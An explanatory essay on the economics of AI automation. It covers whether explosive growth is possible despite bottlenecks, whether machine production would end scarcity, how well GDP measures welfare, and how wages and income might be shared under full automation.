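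Natural resources receive less than 5 percent of income, and Trammell and Korinek see no clear rise. But a small share today doesn't rule out a future bottleneck. If land and machines are complements, the share of a fixed input rises towards 100 percent as everything else becomes plentiful. By the same weak-link formula, if land takes 5 percent of costs and all other inputs become unlimited, output can rise only 20-fold with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, and 3.6-fold with 0.3. Further growth then requires better use of land.

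Research done by machines can offset the drag from fixed resources such as land. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, show that growth explodes if the exponent on machines and the returns to research add up to more than one. If land accounts for 5 percent of costs, the exponent on machines is 0.95 and the returns to research are 0.32, for a sum of 1.27. A 10 percent rise in output then allows 10 percent more machines, which raise output by 9.5 percent, and 10 percent more research, which raises technology and output by another 3.2 percent. Each 10 percent rise therefore leads to a further rise of about 12.7 percent, so growth keeps accelerating. In their model, fixed resources would have to make up about a third of all costs to prevent this.

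FAI doubts that the figure of 0.32 would hold, because it expects the returns to research to fall towards zero as the number of AI researchers multiplies, unless there is a major breakthrough. It also calls the AK model a knife edge, because an exponent on machines even slightly below one brings back diminishing returns. In the land example, an exponent of 0.95 rules out the explosion if technology improves at a fixed rate, but growth is still 20 percent a year.

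### Energy, construction and physical limits

Sunlight limits energy use, but the limit is far above what people use today. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that the Earth receives about 1,000 times as much solar energy as people use, and Trammell and Korinek say more than 5,000 times. If output grew by 30 percent a year and needed energy in proportion, a 1,000-fold margin would last 26 years and a 5,000-fold margin 32. At 2 percent growth, the smaller margin would last about 350 years. Buildings and cities occupy only about 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, so they could expand less than 100-fold. Trammell and Korinek add that rare-earth metals occur in low concentrations throughout the Earth's crust, so the main constraint on mining them is energy.

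The limits set by physics are further away still. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that computers on Earth could in principle run about 10^17 virtual workers, some ten million times the world's population. Supplying each of them with as much energy as a person uses today would cut the possible expansion to between 1,000-fold and 10,000-fold. These margins would allow a few decades of explosive growth before it had to stop, but they don't establish that solar panels could be spread across the deserts fast enough to power it.

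The speed of such changes is a more serious obstacle than their final size. FAI cites the historian Ian Morris, who points out that even 3.5 percent growth for a century would make the world economy about 30 times bigger, and that there are not enough of the resources now in use to support an economy that size. People would have to find replacements, and at 30 percent growth they would have 13 years to do so.

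China's economy has grown by about 10 percent a year for long periods and by about 15 percent in its best years. Erdil and Besiroglu consider a further doubling of that pace plausible if AI helps with the building. They also estimate how cheap AI workers would have to be. Even with no technical progress at all, the economy would grow by more than 30 percent a year if the hardware and electricity for one AI worker cost less than

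s^(10/7) × 150,000 dollars

where s is here the saving rate. At a saving rate of 20 percent, the limit is about 15,000 dollars. That was also their estimate of the actual cost in 2023, if AI could match the efficiency of the human brain. If the brain does ten times as much computing as they assume, which some estimates allow, the calculation fails at 2023 prices. Since the price of computing halves roughly every two and a half years, it would succeed about eight years later. The estimate leaves out robots, and industrial ones cost around 100,000 dollars each.

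Laws can create bottlenecks. If a court or hospital must have a person supervise every decision, supervision becomes a weak link however good the AI is. Erdil and Besiroglu think such rules are unlikely to hold everywhere for decades, because the reward for breaking them would be enormous. They compare the rules to Britain's bans on exporting textile machinery and on the emigration of skilled workers, which smugglers and emigrants evaded from the 1780s until Parliament abandoned the bans in the 1840s. The comparison is weaker for courts, because Britain was trying to keep a technology from spreading abroad, while a country that wants to keep human judges only has to control its own courts.

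Unreliable AI could cause the same problem for firms even without a law. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that it could plausibly block explosive growth if people still had to do a quarter of all tasks and σ were about one-third.

### Fast growth before the last bottleneck

Weak links do not rule out a very large jump in output along the way. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that if machines took over all but a fraction f of tasks, output would rise by a factor of (1/f)^(1/(1−σ)), which is 100 when σ is 0.5 and f is 10 percent. Jones and Tonetti's formula gives a factor of only 10 for the same case. The results differ because Jones and Tonetti hold the input to each remaining task fixed, whereas Erdil and Besiroglu let all the people and equipment freed by automation move into the remaining tasks, so each gets ten times as much input.

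| Share of tasks automated without limit | σ | Output if the other tasks do not change | Output if freed inputs move to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 0.5 | 1.02 times | 1.04 times |
| One-third | 0.3 | 1.2 times | 1.8 times |
| One-third | 0.75 | 3.4 times | 5.1 times |
| Three-quarters | 0.33 | 2 times | 8 times |
| 90 percent | 0.3 | 2.7 times | 27 times |
| 90 percent | 0.5 | 10 times | 100 times |

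For cognitive work, the 19 percent gain thus rises to about 80 percent if displaced workers and their equipment are just as productive elsewhere. Retraining an accountant as an electrician takes time, so 19 percent is a better guide to the first years and 80 percent to the period after people have retrained.

The growth rate depends on how long these gains take. A 100-fold rise over 20 years is growth of 26 percent a year, while the same rise over 50 years is less than 10 percent a year. The rise also requires very large numbers of AI workers. If AI added only nine times the present human input to every task, output could rise at most tenfold, even under full automation. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that the world's computing hardware in 2023 could run at most 100 million simulated workers.

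When tasks are complementary, most of the gain from automation also comes near the end. If σ is 0.5, freed inputs can move to other tasks, and machines take over 1 percent of today's tasks every year, output rises by 2 percent in the first year. It rises by 4 percent in the year when the human share falls from 50 to 49 percent, by 23 percent when the share falls from 10 to 9, and by 56 percent when it falls from 5 to 4. In the historical data, Jones and Tonetti find instead that machines take over a steady fraction of the remaining tasks each year. With a fraction of 1.7 percent and σ at 0.3, output grows steadily at about 2.4 percent a year, and some tasks always remain for humans. Both calculations use the same kind of production function, but they make different assumptions about how quickly machines take over the last tasks.

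Jones gives examples of tasks that AI may not be able to do for decades, such as helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, or running a kindergarten class. In his slides he also points to self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after a 2005 desert race for driverless vehicles. Bayesian Investor expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks matter for growth, and expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. Bayesian Investor argues that AI systems now learn generally enough for skills to carry over from task to task, and that robots mostly need better hardware and more training data. On this view, energy rather than human labour would then limit growth. Language models' recent progress at controlling robots gives this some support, but 2030 looks early given that robots in 2026 still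 struggle to load a dishwasher.

Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of explosive growth this century at about even if AI that can do most or all human work arrives. They regard anything below 20 percent as unreasonably low. The nine counterarguments they consider are not independent, since several hold only if σ is small, so adding up their probabilities would exaggerate the total risk of a slowdown.

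### Whether past patterns hold for AI

Erdil and Besiroglu take their range for the elasticity, 0.45 to 0.87, from studies of capital and labour. Jones and Tonetti treat estimates from such studies as an upper limit for σ between tasks, which is the better reading in a model where firms can also reassign tasks to machines. Both analyses take elasticities estimated from modest changes in prices and wages and apply them to inputs that become hundreds of times more plentiful. FAI raises this objection to forecasts of explosive growth, but it applies equally to precise forecasts of slower growth.

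Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, lists what Jones and Tonetti's model leaves out. The model includes nothing specific to AI. A single stock of ideas improves all tasks together, although inventors have a strong incentive to work on the bottlenecks, where solutions earn the most. Jones himself stresses that weak links earn high returns. The model has no separate loop in which AI improves AI, and no digital workers whose numbers could grow with investment. It also fixes the rate at which research produces ideas, although AI might help scientists combine earlier work and choose better experiments.

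Some of these objections are stronger than others. Inventors have always had reasons to attack bottlenecks, so the historical growth rate of 2 percent already reflects their efforts. Treating ideas as a single stock may even be too generous, because progress in one field often does nothing for another. FAI's example is that a better way of making pizza is not a better way of making hamburgers. The objections about digital workers and self-improving AI are harder to dismiss, because data from 1950 to 2023 can't show the effect of something that barely existed then.

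Coey also questions the assumption that machines and people only replace each other within a task. A nurse with an AI assistant may care for more patients on a night shift, even though no machine can take over the shift. If AI makes people better at the tasks that hold the economy back, those tasks could improve faster than in the past. In the simulations, people improve by 0.5 percent a year, a number that Jones and Tonetti chose by introspection, guided by the low baseline in their historical accounts. If some tasks always need people, that rate determines how fast the economy can grow in the long run.

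## Whether machine production would end scarcity

In the benign version of the singularity, machines take over the last essential tasks, output grows as fast as energy and materials allow, and production on this scale ends scarcity. Whether it would depends on what "scarcity" means, and economists use the word for something broader than poverty.

### Basic needs, nearly free goods and the end of trade-offs

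In 1932 the British economist Lionel Robbins defined economics as the study of behaviour as "a relationship between ends and scarce means which have alternative uses". This is still the most widely used definition, according to Howson (2020), in *The Origins of Lionel Robbins's Essay on the Nature and Significance*. Under it, a thing is scarce when there is too little of it for everything people would like to do with it, so using it one way means giving up another. Flour is scarce because a bakery that turns a sack of it into bread can't also turn it into cake. Air usually isn't, because breathing it takes nothing away from anyone. Time is scarce even for a billionaire, who can't attend a concert and a daughter's wedding on the same evening.

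"Solving" scarcity could mean that everyone has enough food, shelter and medical care. It could mean that most goods cost so little, compared with incomes, that people take what they want without thinking about the price, as they do with tap water in rich countries. Or it could mean that nobody ever has to give up one thing to get another, and only this would end scarcity in Robbins's sense.

Very high output could easily cover basic needs. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) point out in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that billions of people still can't meet theirs. The world already produces more than 10,000 dollars' worth of goods and services per person each year, so poverty depends a lot on who receives the output. A hundredfold rise would make poverty much easier to end, because 1 percent of the new output would equal everything the world produces today,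 but someone would still have to hand over that 1 percent.

High output could also make many goods nearly free, as has already happened with light. The Cambridge economist Diane Coyle, in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), cites Nordhaus's estimate that people had to work three hours to buy an hour of good reading light in the middle of the nineteenth century, but less than half a second by the late twentieth, a more than 20,000-fold reduction. Machines that needed no workers could bring similar price falls for furniture, clothes and meals, although making each item would still use some energy and material.

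No amount of output could remove all trade-offs. Some things people want are not products, and machines have alternative uses. For example, a robot building a house can't build another robot at the same time.

### Keynes's forecast for 2030

John Maynard Keynes made the most famous forecast of abundance in the first year of the Great Depression. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, Keynes (1930) predicted that the standard of living in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high a hundred years later, which requires growth of only 1.4 to 2.1 percent a year. He concluded that, without important wars or much population growth, the "economic problem" might be solved, or at least within sight of solution, by about 2030.

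Keynes used "the economic problem" to mean the struggle for subsistence, which is much narrower than the problem Robbins described two years later. He divided human needs into absolute ones, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, and relative ones, which people feel only because meeting them puts a person above others. He thought relative needs might be insatiable, because they rise with the general level. Absolute needs could be met to the point where people would prefer to devote their further energies to "non-economic purposes". On this view, the economic problem can be solved while people still want things they can't have.

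Keynes proposed a fifteen-hour week, in shifts of three hours a day, to spread the remaining jobs as widely as possible, because he expected people to need some work to be content. It was not an estimate of how much work production would require. He worried more about how people would spend the rest of their time. He thought the rich of his day, whom he called an advance guard, had mostly failed to use their leisure well.

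Keynes's income forecast was good, even though it assumed no major wars or large population growth, and the world then had a world war and a fourfold increase in population. At the long-run US trend of 1.9 percent a year, income per person rises about sixfold in 95 years. His forecast for working time was much less accurate. Full-time workers in Britain and the United States worked nearly 50 hours a week when he wrote and still work around 40. Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* notes that hours stopped falling in the 1980s, and that the well-off have taken most of the productivity gains since then.

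Unequal gains only partly explain why people still work more than the 15 hours a week Keynes predicted. Average income is six times its 1930 level, so an average worker who cut a 40-hour week to 15 hours would still earn more than twice the 1930 average, if employers offered such jobs. Few people seem to want this. Nordhaus sees no sign that people have enough of either goods or leisure.

One reason is that relative needs have grown along with incomes, as Keynes expected. Another is that absolute needs, which Keynes treated as fixed, have grown too. Many things people now consider necessary did not exist in 1930, so twice a 1930 income spent on 1930 goods would feel like poverty.

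### Seaside plots, status and contests

In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch argued that growth cannot satisfy the demand for what he called positional goods, whose value depends on how many other people have them. Examples include a quiet house near the city and a place at a top university. He compared the result to a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees any better.

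Suppose a coast has 100 seaside plots, and 1,000 households would each pay up to a quarter of their income in yearly rent for one. If the owners rent to the highest bidders, the 100 households with the highest incomes get the plots, and the rent settles just above what the household with the 101st-highest income would pay. If that household earns $200,000 a year, the rent is about $50,000.

Suppose 1,000 households compete for 100 seaside plots, and the rent is set by what the 101st household would pay. Machines then raise every household's income a hundredfold, while the prices of ordinary goods stay the same. The 101st household's income rises from 200,000 to 20 million dollars, and the rent it would pay rises from 50,000 to 5 million. The same 100 households live by the sea, and the rent takes the same share of income as before. All 1,000 households can buy far more food, furniture and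 travel, but those who were priced out of a plot are no closer to getting one.

The rent could rise even faster than incomes. If people had all the ordinary goods they wanted and were willing to spend half their income on a plot, the rent would reach 10 million dollars, 200 times its old level. A household can improve its chance of getting a plot only if its income grows faster than other people's, so access to positional goods depends more on who owns the machines than on how much they produce.

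Original works and historical objects would remain scarce, since a machine could make a perfect copy of the *Mona Lisa* for everyone and there would still be only one that Leonardo painted. Political power would remain scarce too. A parliament has a fixed number of seats, and if a town votes on whether to build a bridge, more output can't give both sides what they want.

Some goods are easy to produce in any quantity but still don't satisfy people, because people use them to compete with each other. Philip Trammell, an economist at Stanford, lists military equipment, hacking, legal services, marketing and beauty products as examples in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). If machines gave both sides of a lawsuit ten times as many lawyers, neither side would be more likely to win, but a side that went back to the old number alone would be at a disadvantage.

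Whether such contests would absorb a growing share of the machines' output depends on how much extra spending still improves a side's chance of winning. Trammell suggests that in court, once both sides have enough lawyers, the evidence mostly decides the case and more spending becomes pointless, so the share of income going to lawyers falls. In war, small armies sometimes win by luck, but if enormous forces left nothing to chance, the side that spent more would almost always win. Each side would then have reason to keep spending however much it already had. The military share of output could rise indefinitely, and the economy could grow explosively without making anyone better off.

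### Time, energy and computing power

Everyone has 24 hours a day, and nearly everything people enjoy takes time. Greater abundance makes this limit more painful, because each hour has more attractive uses. Trammell would pay to avoid watching most films, even mildly enjoyable ones, because of the time they take. Appetite, stamina and space at home also limit consumption. Medicine might let people live longer or sleep less, but they would still have to choose how to spend each hour.

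Energy and computing power could grow enormously before reaching physical limits, but their supply is finite at any given date. A good can also become more plentiful and more sought after at the same time, as computing power has. In a June 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Trammell gave a pessimistic reading of Moore's law, in which the value of a computation halves every 18 months because people run out of uses for it so quickly. Patel replied that AI may have ended this pattern. Renting an H100, an Nvidia chip widely used for AI, cost more in 2026 than three years earlier, although the world had far more computing power and better chips. The price rose because smarter models had made an hour on the chip more valuable.

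If machines did all the work, computing power and energy would be the scarce resources. A society could use its machines to make more of today's goods, build more machines or invent better goods, but doing more of one would mean doing less of another. In some models, output becomes infinite on a certain date and this trade-off disappears, but no real economy can reach that point.

### Demand for human care and attention

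People also want some services to come from other people, and machines can't increase the number of hours people have. The average person can receive only as many hours of undivided human attention as the average person gives. If everyone wanted a human companion for 12 hours a day, people would have to spend an average of 12 hours a day as companions to others.

The economist Alex Imas expects human services to stay scarce, though they may not be the main thing that does, since much income may also go to land, energy and computing power. In *What will be scarce?*, he argues that cheap machine-made goods leave people with more money, which they spend on what he calls the relational sector, meaning work whose value comes partly from the person doing it. This sector includes teachers, nurses, therapists and hospitality workers as well as artists. Something similar has already happened in farming,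 which employed about 40 percent of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2 percent today, because people can eat only so much and spent their gains elsewhere.

Imas has some experimental evidence that people value human work for its own sake. With Graelin Mandel, he had people bid for art prints. Being the only copy raised a print's value by 44 percent if a human had made it but by only 21 percent if AI had. In earlier experiments with Kristof Madarasz, people were willing to pay roughly twice as much for a product once they learned that some others, chosen at random, could not have it. The buyers were anonymous, so they could not have been showing off.

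Trammell's essay includes a simple formula that shows how strong this effect could be. Let K be the quantity of machine-made goods per person and L the quantity of human services, and let well-being be

u = 10 · (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Machine-made goods can contribute up to 10 units of well-being and human services at most 1, so the person in this formula cares much more about goods. But each additional unit of goods adds less than the one before. People divide their spending so that the last dollar spent on goods adds as much well-being as the last dollar spent on services. If L stays at 1, the spending shares are as follows.

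| Machine-made goods per person (K) | Share of spending on human services |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 2 | 12% |
| 5 | 52% |
| 10 | 99% |

A tenfold increase in machine-made goods is enough to make them so cheap that nearly all spending moves to human services, even though the goods are still available.

Trammell nevertheless expects the opposite in the long run, because the formula assumes that nobody invents anything. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have used it to predict that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and spend all their money on singers. People today still spend almost nothing on singers, because they buy new products such as cars and smartphones. New products also reduced the original Coca-Cola's share of US soda sales from over 50 percent in 1940 to under 20 percent today, although no competitor could legally sell the same drink.

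Human services also take time. Trammell writes this as

u = (1 − L) · N · (1 − e^(−K)) + L

where L is now the share of a person's time spent on human services and N is the quality of machine-made experiences. An hour with a human performer adds 1 unit, and an hour of the alternative adds N · (1 − e^(−K)). Once the alternative is worth more than 1, the best choice is to spend no time at all with the performer, even if the ticket is free. Trammell gives the example of driverless taxis, which many people already prefer to a car with a driver.

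Imas replies that singers are the wrong comparison, since the relational sector employs nearly 50 million people in the United States. The richest fifth of households spend 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, and the ratio is much higher for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. Trammell answers in the comments that what rich people buy today is a poor guide to what everyone will buy when incomes are higher, because new goods will exist by then. For example, the purchases of someone with 40 times the average income in medieval England would have been a poor guide to what an American on 40,000 dollars buys.

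Much of the evidence on care and teaching doesn't show whether patients would pay extra for a human nurse if a robot were equally good, because spending on nurses and teachers grew while machines could not do their jobs. The evidence from art prints does address this kind of preference, but people care unusually strongly about who makes art. Imas says economists need to collect data on what customers would pay to keep a human involved in each kind of service.

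Imas and Trammell could also both be right, since Imas claims only that human services will remain a substantial part of the economy, while Trammell asks what happens in the limit. Spending on an old product can hold up even as its share of income shrinks. For example, Trammell and Korinek note that people still spend substantial amounts on horses and sailboats, long after motor vehicles took over their main uses.

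### New goods, virtual substitutes and satisfied wants

New inventions also ease positional scarcity by giving people alternatives to things in fixed supply. Farmers have learned to grow more food on less land, and faster transport has brought distant beaches within reach of more people. Machines might build artificial islands, or a simulated coast good enough for someone who mainly wants the view and the sound of the waves. If half of the 1,000 households in the example lost interest in real plots, the rent would fall.

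Substitutes work less well when people want something because others can't have it. A perfect virtual beach available to everyone would not satisfy a household that wants an address its neighbours envy. Faster transport also needs road lanes and flight paths, which Trammell counts among the goods that stay scarce.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes the idea of abundance much further in *Deep Utopia* (2024). He imagines technology so advanced that people no longer need to work, and even shopping, exercise and learning lose their practical purpose because machines could produce the same results without human effort. Much of the book is about whether life in such a world could still have meaning, and Bostrom is fairly hopeful that it could. Like Keynes, he focuses on what people would do with abundance rather than how to achieve it.

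In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick argued that people would refuse to plug into a machine that could give them any experience they liked, because they want to do things and not merely feel as if they had. If he was right, virtual substitutes can never replace everything. In *After Work, We'll Have Each Other*, Collier describes an emerging consensus that relationships are what will remain once machines do all the work. He doubts that this is as attractive as it sounds, and suggests that people who think it through will feel more warmly about the American work ethic.

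Scarcity could also end if people stopped wanting more. O'Neill and colleagues, who belong to the post-growth school, favour a version of this. Members of the school argue that income beyond what people need adds little to well-being, and that rich countries should aim for enough for everyone within the planet's limits. This could end scarcity as Keynes understood it with far less output than a singularity would bring, but it depends on people agreeing about what is enough.

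Some wants have no obvious limit. Trammell mentions extra years of life and philanthropy. Someone who believes that more happy minds make the world better could always use more machines to create happy artificial minds. If such people saved more than everyone else, their wants could eventually determine what most machines produced. People could therefore still compete hard for resources in a society where nearly everyone had enough.

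### Why GDP is a poor measure of abundance

The Dallas Fed's chart shows the benign singularity as a nearly vertical rise in GDP per person, but GDP would not necessarily rise that way even if machines made most goods nearly free. Statisticians calculate real GDP growth by averaging the growth in output of different goods, weighted by how much people spend on each. Because of the Baumol effect, the weight of a good that becomes very cheap usually shrinks, so further increases in its output add little to measured growth. Coyle points out that electricity generation makes up about 2 percent of British GDP, so doubling it would add at most about 2 percent to measured output. Printing, which once changed Europe, makes up 0.5 percent. Coyle expects AI's share to fall similarly if it becomes abundant.

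*When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones, 2026) gives an example in which GDP ranks two worlds in the wrong order. In one world, people consume only food, and food production and GDP grow by 5 percent a year forever. In the other, someone invents the string quartet, whose productivity grows by only 1 percent a year. Spending then shifts towards music, and GDP growth falls towards 1 percent. The people with music are better off, but the world without it eventually has a GDP many times higher.

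GDP can also mislead in the opposite way, by rising without limit while living standards barely change. In an interview for Epoch AI, Trammell imagines an economy where horses are the only good. Doubling the number of horses doubles GDP, so an infinite number of horses would make GDP infinite. But no number of horses would make up for lacking the modern goods a middle-class American has. GDP also counts contest goods in full, so an arms race raises it.

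GDP also leaves out the value people get from goods with a price of zero. Brynjolfsson (2025) proposes a measure called GDP-B, which gives a value to free goods such as Wikipedia and to new goods such as smartphones. It uses reservation prices, the lowest prices at which people would stop using a product. If someone would have to be paid at least 500 dollars to give up free online maps for a year, GDP-B counts a benefit based on that amount, while GDP records nothing.

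### Well-being measured by the price of safety

Trammell and Jones suggest replacing GDP with a measure that does not depend on any list of goods. It starts from the value of a statistical life, which economists calculate from what people will pay to reduce a small risk of death. The US Department of Transportation uses 13.7 million dollars. If 10,000 people each paid 1,370 dollars to avoid a one in 10,000 risk of death, they would together pay that amount and save one life on average.

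People who enjoy their lives more have more to lose by dying, so they should pay more for safety. They also pay more if money means less to them. In the paper's notation, VSL is the value of a statistical life, W is the well-being a person can expect over the rest of their life, and U′ is the well-being that one more dollar of spending would bring:

VSL = W / U′

Trammell, in *Utility Growth and the VSL*, sets the scale of well-being so that being dead counts as zero. To find W, an economist would need to know U′, which nobody can observe. Its growth rate can be worked out from how people save. If people discount the future by ρ (rho) a year and can earn interest at rate i, they save until an extra dollar brings them i − ρ less well-being each year. The growth of lifetime well-being is then

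g_W = g_VSL + ρ − i

Between 1940 and 2024, the value of a statistical life in the United States grew by 6.0 percent a year in current dollars. Trammell and Jones assume that ρ is 1 percent and take an average interest rate of 4.7 percent, so well-being grew by 6.0 + 1 − 4.7, or 2.3 percent a year, and was about seven times as high in 2024 as in 1940. The method needs no price index because inflation raises both the value of a statistical life and the interest rate, and so cancels out. With a different estimate of the value of a statistical life, well-being rises about fivefold. Under the conventional method, which applies a fixed formula to consumption in which each further dollar adds less well-being, it only doubles.

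Trammell and Jones think new and better goods explain the gap. Nathan Rothschild, a very rich banker, died in 1836 of an infection that antibiotics might cure today. No amount of money could have bought them then, so a formula based only on how much people spend leaves out the gain from inventing them. A benign singularity therefore looks more promising if machines invent things that people value than if they mostly produce more of what already exists.

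These estimates are very uncertain, though. An interest rate one percentage point higher would cut the total rise in lifetime well-being since 1940 by more than half. Trammell and Jones report that with a rate four points above that on short-term government debt, lifetime well-being would have fallen by more than half since 1940. Even in their preferred calculation, well-being fell by 0.5 percent a year from 1980 to 2024, a total loss of about a fifth. Such a fall is hard to believe when people were living longer and had many new goods, and it more likely reflects errors in the estimates.

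Full automation would also make the value of a statistical life harder to measure. Much of the evidence comes from the extra pay that workers demand for dangerous jobs, and there would be few such jobs left to study. Measuring prices in hours of work, as Nordhaus did for light, has the same weakness, since it depends on people earning wages.

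## Who would receive the output

In a fully automated economy, most people might no longer live on wages. Output per person is an average, so it can grow without limit while most people gain little. The income from production goes to whoever supplies the labour, machines and land, and machines would do nearly all the work. The benign version of the singularity therefore depends on wages keeping up with output, most people owning machines, or governments passing on part of the owners' income to everyone else.

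### A small share of a large output

Total wages are the labour share multiplied by output. Suppose the labour share falls from 60 to 1 percent while output rises from 100 to 10,000. Total wages then rise from 60 to 100. If output reaches only 1,000, total wages fall to 10. Output has to rise 60-fold just to keep total wages at 60, so an economic explosion that stalled early could leave workers worse off than one that continued.

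In almost every standard model, the labour share falls towards zero under full automation. In the Y = AK + BL economy, workers receive BL, which barely changes, while the machines' output, AK, keeps growing. In his essay for Forethought, Trammell lists six well-known models with this result and compares workers to Italians, who together earn less than the rest of the world because there are fewer of them. Italians still earn more than they would if no other country existed, because they can trade. Wages can likewise rise even as the labour share approaches zero.

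A lasting preference for human performers or carers could keep the labour share up. Trammell points out that much of this labour income might go to a few star entertainers, which would not help the typical worker.

### What moves the wage

Wages rise steeply in Nordhaus's simulation because machines are imperfect substitutes for workers, so each worker becomes more valuable as the number of machines grows. In the standard formula, if only the machines improve or increase in number, the wage rises in proportion to Y^(1/ε), where Y is output and ε (epsilon) is the elasticity of substitution between machines and labour. The table applies this formula to an economy whose labour share starts at 60 percent and whose output rises a hundredfold.

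| Elasticity of substitution | Wage, compared with the start | Labour share |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 40 times | 24% |
| 2 | 10 times | 6% |
| 9 | 1.7 times | 1% |
| Perfect substitutes | unchanged | 0.6% |

In this model more machines never lower wages, so wages cannot fall by five-sixths at any elasticity. Trammell and Korinek explain this by comparing robots to immigrants. If immigrants have the same skills as existing workers, wages return to their old level once firms have built enough equipment for everyone. If their skills differ, some local workers may lose, but total local wages rise. Total wages can fall only if machines compete with workers for a resource such as land or equipment, or if automation outpaces investment.

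At its present share of costs, scarce land would do little to hold down wages. If land accounts for 5 percent of costs and only the machines improve, wages still rise as long as the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers is below 20. Even if machines replace workers perfectly, a hundredfold rise in output lowers the wage by only about a fifth. With a land share of one-third, it would lower the wage by 90 percent, because machines and workers would be competing for a much more important resource.

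Competition for equipment could be more serious. Suppose investors can buy either ovens for bakers or robots that need no workers. If robots become more productive, ovens must earn a higher return too, which happens only when each baker has fewer of them. In Trammell and Korinek's version, with α at one-third, making robots four times as productive cuts equipment per worker to one-eighth of its earlier level and halves the wage. Wages rise only if productivity in the jobs people still do improves more than half as fast as robot productivity.

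### Automation against investment

Automation can also move faster than people can build machines. Korinek and Suh (2024) model this in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, where AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can perform every task people can. They rank tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them, and assume machines become able to do ever harder ones. Workers earn more than machines as long as there are more machines per automated task than workers per remaining human task. If automation gets ahead of investment, the same machines are spread over more tasks while workers crowd into fewer, and pay falls until a worker earns only as much as a machine.

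Wages can fall well before full automation. In the model's calibration, firms have automated 61 percent of tasks, labour receives 66 percent of income, and there are 4.6 units of capital per worker. If the automated share jumped to 70 percent before anyone built more machines, the wage would fall by 17 percent. At 82 percent, the wage would be 64 percent lower and output 31 percent higher, although people would still do nearly a fifth of all tasks.

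Investment can repair the damage, given enough time. In this economy the number of machines eventually grows by 18 percent a year. If some tasks always remain for people, long-run wage growth depends on the pace of automation.

| Remaining human tasks automated each year | Long-run wage growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 5% | 10% |
| 9% | 18% |
| 15% | 6% |
| More than 18% | 0%, after wages collapse |

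Faster automation is good for workers up to a rate of 9 percent a year, because it makes better use of plentiful machines. Above that rate, investment cannot keep up with automation. If the supply of human tasks eventually runs out, wages collapse no matter how much people save.

Korinek and Suh simulate full automation after 20 years and after 5, a range they take from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. In the slower case, wages rise slightly, then collapse before machines can do every task, and output eventually grows by 18 percent a year. In the faster case, wages collapse after about three years. They also simulate a burst of automation that leaves a long tail of difficult tasks to people, as might happen if AI took over office work first. Wages collapse in that case too, but start to recover around the ninth year, once investment has caught up.

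Trammell and Korinek doubt that the data can show how low wages would be. Korinek and Suh assume that a worker and a unit of capital are equally productive at an automated task. But people and machines mostly do different tasks today, and a model in which workers were far more productive at automated tasks would fit the same national accounts. In that model the final wage would be higher, perhaps above today's. The simulations also hold general productivity constant. If AI also did the research, productivity would rise and raise the wage.

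Society could also slow automation. Korinek and Suh find that this could raise wages considerably but would sacrifice a growing fraction of output. Reserving enough jobs for people, such as those of judges and priests, would raise wages similarly, even after machines could do those jobs.

### Work after machines can do all the essential tasks

In *We Won't be Missed*, Yale economist Restrepo (2025) considers an economy after the transition, when AI can do every job if it has enough computing power. Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which can stay at a fixed level without holding back growth. Likely bottlenecks include energy, food, logistics and science, while crafts, hospitality and design may be supplementary. Machines eventually do all types of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, because a fixed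 number of workers would otherwise limit growth. People may keep some of the supplementary work, because the computing power needed to automate it is worth more elsewhere.

An employer will not pay a person more than it would cost to have a computer do the same work. In automated work, the wage equals that cost. In supplementary work that only people do, the wage is below that cost, because otherwise firms would have switched to machines. People who keep jobs that machines have not taken may therefore not see their pay rise.

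More efficient AI doesn't necessarily lower this cap. If AI became twice as efficient at every job, replacing an accountant would take half as much computing, but each unit of computing would also produce twice as much elsewhere and so cost twice as much. The cap on accountants' pay would stay the same. It would fall only if AI improved faster at accounting than at other work.

Labour's share then depends on how much computing power people's work can replace. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at about 10^21 operations a second and a human brain's at 10^16 to 10^18. At the lower figure, eight billion brains would perform about 8 × 10^25. For the labour share to fall to 1 percent, machines would need about a hundred times that, which is eight million times their present capacity. If capacity kept doubling every ten months, as the capacity of Nvidia's chips has, this would take about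 19 years. The calculation assumes that AI already does all bottleneck work and uses no more computing power than a brain.

Restrepo nevertheless proves that total wages would be higher than before AGI. If they were lower, some workers could move to a zone without AI, produce as they used to, and earn their old wages there. The proof assumes that workers need nothing except their own skills, so it does not rule out the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's simulations. Bakers who moved to such a zone would need ovens, and would have to pay the higher return that capital could earn elsewhere. The argument then shows only that the combined income of the bakers and the oven owners would not fall, so bakers who own no ovens could still earn less than before.

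The path to this economy could be smooth or abrupt. If a shortage of computing power delays automation, people move gradually out of the tasks that machines take over, and total wages rise throughout. If computing power is plentiful and the delay comes from developing the AI, firms automate a task as soon as the software works. People who can do tasks that machines still cannot do might earn very high wages for a while, then suddenly lose them when AI can do the last of those tasks.

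### Who owns the machines

The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that, without strong redistribution, wealth becomes more concentrated with each generation because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Most economists thought he overlooked diminishing returns, which counteract this by lowering the return on capital and raising wages as capital accumulates. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, accept this objection for the past but expect full automation to end this effect.

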